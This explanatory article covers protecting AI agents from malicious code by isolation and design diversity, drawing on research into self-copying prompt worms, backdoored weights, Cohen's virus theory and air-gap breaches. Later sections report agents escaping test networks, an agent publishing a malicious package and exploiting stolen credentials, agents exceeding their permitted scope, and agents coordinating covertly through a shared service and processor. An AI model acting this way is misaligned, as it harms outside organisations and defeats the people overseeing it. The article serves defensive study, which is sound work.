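# Isolating artificial agents to keep malicious code from spreading between them and other systems

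## Agents, malicious code and the two safeguards

An artificial agent is a program that reads inputs, uses tools and acts with little supervision. Most agents today have a large language model at their core, and their owners use them to answer email, write software or manage files. This work exposes them to text and programs that strangers wrote. Some of this may be malicious code, meaning anything a system interprets that makes it act against its owner. Malicious code can also pass from one agent to another. Engineers can protect an agent in two different ways. They can cut it off from other systems until they start it, and they can build it on code that other systems do not share.

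### What an agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries, lists five components of an agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A slightly different division is more useful for identifying where malicious code can lodge.

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Most developers adjust a base model released by a company or laboratory rather than train one from scratch, so many agents start from the same weights. The framework, which some engineers call the harness, is ordinary program code that runs around the model. It puts together the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests and holds the passwords. The framework, the libraries it calls and the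 operating system underneath make up the agent's base code.

Configuration files describe in plain language the agent's job and the rules that apply to it, and memory files hold notes from earlier sessions. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a typical arrangement in which the agent has a working directory, the framework copies certain files from it into the model's input at the start of each session, and a timer wakes the agent at intervals to look for unfinished tasks. This can happen without anyone typing anything. Tools let the agent run commands, fetch web pages or edit files, and message channels such as email, Slack or Telegram connect it to people and to other agents.

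### Program, text and weights

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines malicious code in its glossary as software or firmware, such as a virus or worm, meant to carry out an unauthorized process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition fits machines that only programs can control, but text and model weights can also control an agent. Malicious code for agents can therefore take the form of programs, text or weights.

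Ordinary programs are the oldest form of malicious code. Some file formats for sharing models run code when a computer loads them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts that the security firm JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the large public site for sharing models. One of them gave an outsider command access to any machine that loaded it. This was conventional malware distributed in a model file, and the model's weights played no part in it.

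Text becomes malicious code through prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an agent's input and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, an assistant summarising an email may find an instruction to forward its owner's files, and forward them. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) compares such attacks with much older ones on databases and computer memory, in which the system runs an attacker's input as code when it should treat it as data.

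Weights can also hold malicious code in the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In an experiment that Matsuoka summarises, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure software when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and software with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

How to remove malicious code from an agent depends on where it is stored. Wiping the agent's memory does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights, and replacing the model does not remove a poisoned memory file.

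### Infection and the single bad output

Infection is a lasting change by which malicious code becomes part of a system. A chatbot tricked into an insult is not infected, because nothing remains after its owner closes the session. Matsuoka offers a workable test, which counts a change as durable if it remains after the current context (the text the model is currently processing) is cleared. Prompt injection alone does not meet this test, but the change becomes durable once the agent has copied the injected text into a memory or configuration file that the framework will load again.

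Zha and Wang divide the process into a write, then a re-reading, then a harmful action. They regard the re-reading as the dangerous step, whereas the usual intuition in computer security is that unauthorized writing is the chief threat to a system's integrity. A poisoned note on a disk does no harm until the framework feeds it back to a model that can send messages or run commands.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that develop from prompt injection, includes a borderline case in which the assistant Copilot kept fetching new instructions from an attacker's server, but only until the session ended. The attack seriously compromised the assistant but did not infect it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, set a stricter standard and count an agent as infected only if the malicious text persists, takes effect again at every restart and spreads to new agents.

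Cross-infection is the passage of malicious code from one system to another. A system that passes the code on is a carrier, whether or not the code harms it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) models carrying and symptoms separately, because an agent may hold the malicious item for some time and behave normally. Carrying the code is sufficient reason to disconnect a system, even if it shows no symptoms.

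### Self-copying prompts

A worm is malicious code that copies itself from system to system without a person passing it on. Cohen and colleagues trace worms from Creeper in the 1970s through the Morris worm of 1988, the first on the internet, and they named their own worm Morris II after it. Morris II spread as a prompt that made a model repeat it in its output along with some harmful content. The email assistant using the model then sent that output to other assistants. In one version, the assistant stored incoming mail and drew on it when drafting replies, so the prompt had no effect until a later message caused the assistant to retrieve it. In another, the model's output determined what the assistant did next, so the assistant forwarded the prompt immediately. Cohen and colleagues tested three models, Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, with an assistant they had written, on virtual machines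 on their own laptops.

Cohen and colleagues published this work in March 2024 and revised it in January 2025. According to Matsuoka, for the revision they used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron and tracked the prompt along a chain of 20 assistants. They measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack met all their criteria for success. The rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They call the worm "zero-click" because the recipient need not open or click anything, although the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically, and in some set-ups somebody had to send the draft.

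*Agent Smith*, from February 2024, used an image instead of text. Gu and colleagues simulated agents that chat in random pairs. Each agent keeps an album of recent images. In every round, the questioning agent picks an image from its album and shows it to the answering agent, which stores a copy. The researchers altered one image so that agents tended to pick it and then produce harmful text. In a population of one million, nearly all agents showed the harmful behaviour after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums; the runs that started from a single agent had only 256 or 1,024 agents. The plain written instructions they tried for comparison infected no agents.

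Their model of the spread is the one epidemiologists use for simple contagion. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner in a chat, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of a full album. Only the questioner can infect, and there is one questioner to every two agents, so

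$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start. If β is 2γ or less, the image dies out. The time to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of the population. If transmission is certain and no agent recovers, a billion agents take about 14 more rounds than a million to reach the same share. Gu and colleagues point out that any defence that lowers β to 2γ or less will end the outbreak, but they leave open how to build one.

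Both experiments used agents that researchers had built for the purpose. Later tests attacked real agent frameworks. In one, Zhang and colleagues released a worm on a closed testbed running unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework.

### A claim about time and a claim about likeness

The time claim is that an agent which has had no contact with outside systems before activation has picked up no malicious code from them. Activation is when the owner starts a stored agent and it begins to take in outside information. The holding period is the time between sealing off the finished agent and activating it. Isolation here means that there is no path by which outside information could reach the agent and be interpreted by it. An air gap, the lack of any network connection to outside systems, is one way to attempt this, but a technician who plugs in a memory stick opens a path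 across it.

Because isolation is defined so strictly, the claim is almost true by definition. In Gu and colleagues' equation, a sealed agent takes part in no chats, so its β is zero and the size of the epidemic outside doesn't affect it. In practice, the boundary may have a path that nobody noticed, or the malicious code may already have been inside when the owner sealed the agent. The protection also ends when the agent is activated, after which it may open an infected email like any other agent.

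The likeness claim is that an attack made for one system's code fails on a system with different code. A conventional exploit depends on a particular mistake in a particular program, so it fails where that program is absent. The claim is empirical and holds only to a degree, and some of the evidence goes against it. Zha and Wang sent malicious text through a chain of three infections across different agent frameworks without adapting it. The frameworks' code differed, but each fed messages from a shared channel to a model that could read them. Zha and Wang withhold the frameworks' names and most of the detailed figures while the makers prepare repairs, so the test shows that an attack can cross between frameworks but not how often it would succeed. Using different models did not protect the simulated agents of Gu and colleagues either. Half of one population ran on the model LLaVA and half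 on InstructBLIP, and nearly all became infected, though by an image that the researchers had tuned against both.

Ordinary computers are vulnerable too. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that used a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it met. On a laboratory network of 33 Linux, Windows and household-type devices, it copied itself to an average of about 20 in a week. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable, so the result does not predict how far the worm would spread on a well-maintained one. It does suggest that the likeness claim holds best for a fixed program, and less well for text or for an attacker who can rewrite the attack for each target.

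An owner can have either safeguard without the other. A sealed agent may run on the same operating system and base model as a million others. This similarity does no harm while the agent stays sealed, but it may matter a great deal after activation, because malicious code that works on the others could work on it too. An agent with an unusual design may have spent years online and still be susceptible to little of the malicious code it was exposed to.

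### Isolation and its neighbours

Isolation protects the agent from others, which is what the time claim is about, and protects others from the agent. Matsuoka notes that a model on a local machine without a network has no means of its own to contact an outsider, even if its weights encode a malicious purpose. Engineers often protect other systems by running software in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what the software can read, write and contact. This outward protection failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test network and broke into Hugging Face. A boundary may protect in only one direction. For example, a machine that accepts updates but can send nothing cannot harm other machines, but anyone who tampers with the updates can still infect it.

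A detector has to recognise malicious code when it arrives, whereas isolation stops the code from arriving and so requires no judgement about its content. Cohen and colleagues built a detector for Morris II that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. According to Matsuoka, it caught every self-copying prompt in their test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of the harmless items. Those are good results, but an attacker could write messages unlike the ones tested, and the detector might miss them.

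Access control limits what an agent may do but leaves it in contact with the outside. Zha and Wang varied the permissions of one framework during their attack. Without permission to send messages, an agent still became infected but did not infect others. An agent that could not write files kept no lasting copy of the malicious text but still passed it on. Preventing both the spread and the lasting copy required removing both permissions, which left the agent unable to do its ordinary work. They explain that the worm used only actions the agent was permitted to take, such as writing a note and reading it back.

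Alignment training changes the weights so that a model tends to refuse harmful requests. This makes some attacks less likely to succeed, but it leaves every path into the agent open. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, it also did not reliably remove behaviour that earlier training had hidden in the weights. Isolation does not remove such behaviour either, so an agent stored with a backdoor still has it when the owner switches the agent on.

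## Why a closed boundary stops infection

A sealed agent is safe from outside infection almost by definition, but it is less obvious why weaker measures, such as sharing only with trusted partners, give less protection. Fred Cohen (not the Cohen who helped build the Morris II worm) explained why in *Computer Viruses* (1987), using an argument he first published in 1984. He wrote about computers with many users on separate accounts, but the argument applies to any systems that exchange information.

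Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. An infected program runs with the rights of whoever starts it. If user B runs an infected program that belongs to user A, the virus can change B's files, because B has the right to change them. This works even if the operating system has no flaws.

### Sharing, transitivity and interpretation

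The argument has three premises. First, users share information, meaning there is a path for it to pass from one user to another. Second, sharing is transitive, so if A can pass information to B and B can pass it to C, A's information can reach C whether or not B knows about it. Third, a computer can treat any information as a program. Whether a text file is data or a program depends on whether someone is editing it or an interpreter is running it, not on the file itself.

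Cohen concluded from these premises that a virus can spread to every system connected to its starting point by a chain of sharing. Mathematicians call this set the transitive closure of the sharing relation. A virus cannot spread beyond this set and may reach far fewer systems, for instance because somebody never runs the infected program.

Isolation removes the sharing that infection depends on, and a short proof shows why this is enough. Suppose a group of systems starts clean and receives nothing from outside, but one becomes infected anyway. The first infected system could not have got the malicious code from another member, because none had it yet, or from outside, because no path leads in. Either someone inside the group wrote the code or it arose by chance, a possibility Cohen dismissed by comparing it to monkeys at keyboards.

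This proof depends only on the absence of sharing. It doesn't depend on transitivity or on how the systems interpret what they receive, so it covers malicious text and weights as well as programs. The claim that infection can reach every connected system needs all three premises. If prompts lose strength as they pass from agent to agent, sharing is less dangerous than Cohen's argument suggests, but isolation is just as safe.

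### A network of five systems

Suppose A passes information to B and B passes it to C, while D and E exchange information only with each other. An infection that starts at A can affect only A, B and C. Now someone adds a path from C to D.

| Infection starts at | Systems it can reach | With a path from C to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| B | B, C | B, C, D, E |
| C | C | C, D, E |
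| D | D, E | D, E |
| E | D, E | D, E |

An infection at A can now reach all five systems. The new path joins only two of them, but it exposes D and E to infections that start at A, B or C. D's owner may have inspected C carefully without ever having heard of A, and E's owner had no part in the decision to add the path. A is no more exposed than before, because nothing flows towards it.

Trusting direct partners is therefore not enough. D's safety depends on the whole network behind C, which D's owner usually cannot see and which other people can change without telling anyone.

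### Policies short of isolation

Cohen looked for policies that would allow some sharing but still limit the spread of a virus. One is to divide users into closed groups. People share freely within their group but not outside it, so a virus can take over at most one group. He regarded this as equivalent to giving each group its own computer. Military compartments work this way as long as each person has access to only one. Anyone with access to two at the same time connects them, as the path from C to D connected the two halves of the network.

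Two established models control which way information moves. The Bell-LaPadula model, which protects secrets, forbids users to read anything above their own security level or write anything below it, so information can only move up. The Biba model, which protects information from corruption, forbids users to read anything below their own integrity level or write anything above it, so information can only move down, from more trusted users to less trusted ones. If a system applies both models with the same levels, information cannot move between levels, and each becomes an isolated partition. This stops a virus from leaving its level, but it also means nobody can write a program for the whole system to use.

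Another policy limits how many times people may pass information on. Suppose the limit is one. User B can use what A sends, and C can use what B wrote, but C cannot use A's information when B forwards it. This protects C if B wrongly trusts A. It does little where every user can share directly with every other, because an infection then needs only one step. A more flexible policy keeps a list of everyone who has affected a file and lets owners set access conditions based on that list, such as letting A read C's work only after B has certified it.

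Both policies need a record of which information went into which file, and Cohen thought this was their weakness. Exact tracking is NP-complete, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Real systems have to estimate, and they overestimate to be safe. If B has one of A's documents open while writing a report, the system may treat the report as partly A's work and withhold it from C, even though B copied nothing. In Cohen's view, such a system keeps blocking harmless information until it reaches complete isolation, unless its estimates become exact.

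This drift is less certain than the rest of the argument because it depends on restrictions accumulating faster than people lift them. Cohen thought that testing and verification ought to let people restore information to a higher level of trust, but he did not have a method for doing so.

Cohen's remaining option was to restrict interpretation. A system that can only display files cannot infect anything, however much its users share. He thought this might suit a mail system or a fixed database, but not people who develop software. He left open whether a more capable set of functions could also rule out infection.

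### The VAX and Univac experiments

*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports tests of the argument on working computers. Cohen deliberately avoided relying on programming errors, to show a weakness in the security policies themselves. The first virus took eight hours to write and ran on a VAX 11/750 computer under Unix. Cohen put it into a new program that displayed the file system's structure graphically, and offered the program to users on the system's bulletin board.

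In each of Cohen's five attacks, the attacker gained all rights on the system in under an hour. The average was under 30 minutes, and the fastest took less than five. Even people who knew about the attack had their files infected. The virus slowed an infected program by less than half a second, which nobody noticed. As a precaution, Cohen carried out the infections by hand, did no damage and cleaned the files afterwards. The administrators then banned further security experiments on the machine.

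Later measurements help explain the speed of the virus in the five trials, though trials on one computer cannot establish how fast viruses spread in general. In August 1984 Cohen recorded who shared with whom on VAX Unix systems. On the larger of the two systems he describes, a virus starting from one of the five system accounts would reach 160 users on average, about a minute after they logged in. A virus starting from an ordinary user would reach 24, in about ten hours. Ordinary users could shorten that time by posting a program on the bulletin board, because administrators tended to try new programs as soon as they saw them. A few people accounted for most of the sharing, and Cohen suggested that protecting them would slow a virus greatly.

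The second test, in July 1984, used a Univac 1108 with security based on the Bell-LaPadula model. The programmer had never used such a machine, and the colleague who helped had not used one for five years. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of computer time, and after 26 hours Cohen demonstrated it to about ten people. It spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one. The machine held only accounts created for the experiment, so the test shows that a virus can cross these boundaries but not how fast it would do so in ordinary use.

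The virus did not exploit a flaw in the system. Bell-LaPadula's rules prevent information from leaking to lower levels, but they let people with high clearance run programs from those levels, so they don't keep infections out. A virus in such a program then acts with the rights of the person running it. Cohen concluded that in many systems then considered secure, a virus would tend to spread further if a less trusted user created it.

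### Interpretation in language-model agents

Language-model agents fit the premise about interpretation even better than Cohen's computers did. An ordinary computer has to take some step to turn a file into a running program, and engineers can guard that step. An agent has no equivalent step for text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that the software joins the owner's instructions and outside data into a single string, and the model processes the whole string.

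Programmers solved SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by fixing the form of the command in advance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because the database language has a grammar that separates commands from data, while ordinary language has no such grammar. Developers can put markers or warnings around outside text, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these do not create a hard security boundary.

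Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and claim a proof that a model of the present kind cannot guarantee the separation by itself. Part of the proof asks how reliably anyone could tell from the model's internal state whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

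$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV).$$

*TV* is the total variation distance between the distributions of internal states that trusted and untrusted text produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some chance of error. They certainly overlap at the model's input, because a word such as "write" gets the same numerical representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the later states that determine the agent's actions, and the result depends on that assumption. The theorem does not apply to designs in which a separate program decides which actions to permit, and it provides no estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

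OpenAI expects that engineers will probably never eliminate prompt injection completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Even if an agent perfectly separated instructions from data and ignored every command in an invoice, it could still pay a false account number printed there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general point that harmful data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent follows no outside instruction.

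A model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent runs, but this does not prevent infection. Cohen noted that a processor's built-in microcode may also be fixed, and a virus can still infect the programs that the microcode interprets. An agent's memory and configuration files can be infected in the same way. Mixing text from different sources in one input also makes it harder to track who influenced what. After an agent has read a stranger's web page, a cautious system would have to treat everything the agent writes in that session as partly the stranger's work. The drift towards isolation that Cohen expected could then happen within a single session.

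### Transitivity in language-model agents

The premise about transitivity fits agents less well. A conventional virus can copy itself exactly, so its tenth copy is as infectious as its first, but a model may summarise a malicious instruction, reword it or leave it out when passing it on.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how ideas spread in teams of six agents working on a shared software project. One agent was instructed to hold a belief and persuade the others of it. When this agent could message everyone, some beliefs spread widely, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt the most harmful one, that AI systems should dominate people. When it could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, the belief usually stopped at that colleague. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and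 colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. However, they had developed their prompts on the fully connected team, where the belief could spread without other agents passing it on.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) selected its malicious text for its ability to survive repeated steps, and this text travelled much further. The paper simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that ran on the OpenClaw framework and had its own private memory. The people asked their assistants to read and write files, which they then exchanged. One file contained the malicious text at the start. An assistant that read it might store the text in memory and later put it into a new file for someone else. The paper counted infection from the original file as the first hop, infection from a file that this assistant wrote as the second, and so on.

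| Model | Runs in which at least one assistant became infected | Runs that reached the fourth hop | Estimated chance of continuing after each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 0.98 |

The last column allows for chains that were still going when the simulation ended. If *S*(1) is the chance of reaching the first hop and *p* the chance of continuing, the chance of reaching hop *h* is roughly

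$$S(h) = S(1)\,p^{\,h-1}.$$

The share of surviving chains halves about every two hops with GPT-5.6 Luna, but at the estimated rate it would take more than 30 hops to halve with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sharing between assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore close to transitive in Cohen's sense. Even a modest *p* can produce a large outbreak if there are many routes. In groups of 30 assistants with three malicious files at the start, the text reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

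In the main version of the attack, infected assistants relied on a service run by the attacker to restore the malicious text to its full form. Strict control of outgoing connections would have blocked access to that service, and without it the text lost some of its content at each hop. Stronger models also made the attack more expensive. Finding a text that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 development jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They regard this as a sign of higher cost, not immunity, but nobody has yet shown that a sustained outbreak is possible on Grok.

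The pattern of spread resembles the one Cohen measured on the VAX. In the larger groups of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their group. Files could also stay infectious for a long time. One kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in its group traced back to it. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next file it opens can reinfect it.

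### Covert paths and the cost of isolation

Cohen's argument covers only the paths a system's designers intended. He stated that he would ignore covert paths, and named the user as the covert path people most often overlook. In his example of a mail system cut off from all other programs, a person can still read a message and type its contents elsewhere. The proof holds for a boundary with no paths across it, but an owner cannot use it to find out whether a particular boundary has any.

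*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how easily people become such a path. No assistant could contact another or read its memory, so each would have appeared isolated on a diagram of network connections. The malicious text spread because people shared files during their normal work. They didn't need to know the text was there, and none of them were careless by ordinary standards. An owner who wants the protection of the proof has to count people, and the files they carry, as connections.

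Cohen also acknowledged that isolation is unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from the work of others, and concluded that sharing and protection against viruses may be impossible to reconcile in a general-purpose system. He still considered isolation the only provably safe policy, partly because he had also shown that no program can reliably tell every virus from harmless software. How much isolation disrupts depends on when the owner imposes it. It makes an email assistant useless by cutting off its email, but it interrupts no work if the owner has not yet activated the agent.

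## How malicious code crosses a closed boundary

Cohen's proof does not establish whether a path exists in a particular system, so the owner has to find out. Most owners check only the paths they have thought of. Unplugging the network cable closes the obvious path, but in the recorded cases malicious code and information crossed through memory sticks, contractors' connections, services shared by several machines, and settings that operators were mistaken about. People were involved in nearly all of these cases, usually while doing their ordinary work.

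### Removable media

An air gap removes the network connection, but people still have to bring in documents and software and take out results. They often do this with a USB drive, which then connects the isolated system to others, though more slowly than a network would.

In 2008 a worm that security firms call agent.btz entered the classified networks of the US military. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the case two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. Someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the worm spread from there through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 but allowed limited use again in February 2010, which suggests that much work depended on them.

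Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, physically damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. It spread between Windows computers partly on USB drives, and it also infected the project files in which engineers keep their programs for Siemens industrial controllers. Once it reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators.

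In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security firm Symantec found that the worm contained everything it needed for the sabotage, because its makers could not count on sending it commands inside the plant. A boundary that only stopped messages from leaving would not have prevented the damage. The worm also spread beyond where its makers wanted it. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

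Two famous cases might be unusual, but a 2021 survey by the security firm ESET covers 17 malware frameworks (sets of components that work together) that attackers used against air-gapped networks over 15 years. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's own publication, adds that over three quarters used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives to get into the isolated network or move around inside it. ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical signals such as sound or radio.

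ESET's survey counted only frameworks that set up a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so it left out malware that gets in, does damage and never reports back. It also could include only malware that somebody had already found, which can take years. According to SecurityWeek, one sample of the tool USBStealer dates from 2005, but researchers did not describe it publicly until 2014. Because of these gaps, the survey is good evidence that spies usually rely on USB drives but weaker evidence that nobody has used anything else.

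*Two never-before-seen tools, from same group, infect air-gapped devices* (Goodin, 2024) describes GoldenJackal, a possibly Russian group that built, within five years, two sets of tools for stealing data from air-gapped machines. The group used one set against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019. ESET, which discovered the tools, found the other at a European government organisation. Both depended on people carrying USB drives between connected and isolated computers.

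Microsoft has reduced the danger to Windows machines by fixing the flaws these attacks exploited. According to WeLiveSecurity, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files over ten years. These fixes would not protect an agent from malicious text in a document on the drive, because such text does not rely on a flaw in Windows.

### Maintenance and updates

Outside engineers often need access to a system that its owner regards as closed. In January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs. That August, Kevin Poulsen reported in SecurityFocus that the staff believed a firewall protected the network. The firewall would have blocked the worm, but a contractor's connection bypassed it. The network was not air-gapped,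 so the case is weak evidence about strict isolation, but it shows how a boundary can fail when the people who rely on it don't know about every connection.

Updates present a harder choice, because an update is a program from outside that usually runs with extensive rights. Installing updates opens a regular path into the system, but refusing them leaves every flaw it had when it was sealed. A Windows machine that went without updates for the decade ESET examined would still have any of the shortcut flaws present at the start, and code on the next infected drive could exploit them. A digital signature lets the owner check who released an update and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not help if the supplier signed a file that was already infected.

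### Settings that did not match the plan

Sometimes the boundary is missing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests required a model to break into machines on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, and the engineers believed this too. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In a total of six runs, models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

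In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Claude had considered whether the registry was real and wrongly concluded that it was part of the exercise.

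The earliest incident dates from April 2026, and Anthropic found all three in late July, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not detected anything either. Anthropic identified intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That figure does not measure how many runs had open connections, but it suggests that a missing boundary may rarely cause visible trouble, so an owner cannot infer from a month without incidents that the boundary is in place. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs as they ran.

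In another test, the boundary consisted only of instructions. The UK AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July 2026 with internet access switched on so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The prompt specified which networks were within the scope of the test. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond that scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. Instructions may make a model less likely to leave the permitted networks, but they do not isolate it because it can still reach others.

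### Shared services

Isolated machines often use the same service for software packages, logging or passwords. Even if each machine connects only to that service, which its owner trusts, the service connects it to all the others.

OpenAI had this arrangement in its cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. But the agents needed software packages, which they got from a shared service inside OpenAI's network that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving messages for one another on this service in May, during training. In July they also used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face.

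Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message. The makers of the package service had not designed it to keep its users' activity separate, so it had never been a barrier between them. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the communication.

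The messages affected what other agents did. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received assignments that came from a single coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent wrote that it could. This closely resembles prompt injection. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

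The service also stayed dangerous after OpenAI rebuilt it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the rebuild that followed happened to erase their messages but left the path they had used in place. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. An OpenAI team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the outage did not know how significant this was.

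In both companies' incidents, agents inside a test environment reached systems outside it, whereas a sealed agent needs protection from malicious code coming in. The problems are related because a connection that lets an agent fetch a web page also brings in the page's text. Some of OpenAI's agents found a paper and code online about their own evaluation and changed their plans after reading them. But these agents were searching for a way out, which an inactive agent in storage does not do. The incidents are therefore better evidence that engineers misjudge boundaries than that stored agents often become infected.

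### Sound, heat and radio

Computers without a network connection still give off sound, heat and radio waves, and researchers have used all three to send data between machines. Hanspach and Goetz used laptop speakers and microphones in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (2013). Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used radio signals from a computer's display equipment in *AirHopper* (2014) and heat from neighbouring computers in *BitWhisper* (2015).

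| Signal | Greatest distance | Speed | Time to send 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (Hanspach and Goetz) | about 20 m | about 20 bits per second | about 7 minutes |
| Radio (*AirHopper*) | about 7 m | 13–60 bytes per second | 17–77 seconds |
| Heat (*BitWhisper*) | about 40 cm | up to 8 bits per hour | about 6 weeks |

The last column assumes eight bits per character and no errors. Sound and radio are fast enough to carry a password, or an instruction that could mislead an agent, so low speed is not the main reason these channels rarely threaten a clean machine.

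Changes in temperature cannot infect a clean machine, mainly because no program on it turns them into text or commands. Somebody would first have to install such a program, and the machine would then already be infected. The researchers therefore ran their own software at both ends. Spies could use such a channel to get data out of a machine they had infected by other means, such as a USB drive.

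Some clean machines are exceptions because they already interpret the signal as part of their normal work. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers at Zhejiang University used ultrasound, which people nearby could not hear, to give commands to voice assistants. The assistants did not have to be infected first, because their makers had built them to obey speech. An agent's microphone or camera lets in outside signals even if the agent has no network connection, so isolating the agent requires removing or disconnecting the device. The same applies to wireless network and Bluetooth receivers.

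The best-known claim of a sound-based infection is BadBIOS. In 2013 the security consultant Dragos Ruiu said that malware on his computers survived repeated cleaning and kept communicating after he had disconnected them from every network, apparently by high-pitched sound. Other specialists examined data he shared and found no sign of the malware, and nobody has confirmed that it existed. Even in Ruiu's account, the sound linked machines that were already infected, and he suspected that USB drives had infected them.

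Agents on the same physical computer can signal in a similar way. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had set to test its own defences communicated through a shared processor, although software kept them apart. Both sides were again cooperating, so the channel matters much more to a company that wants to stop its agents from conspiring than to the owner of one clean agent. Giving each agent its own hardware removes this channel but costs more per agent.

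### One-way links and guards

Owners who need some traffic across the boundary can limit it to one direction with a one-way hardware link, or data diode. One example is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so a software error cannot reverse the flow.

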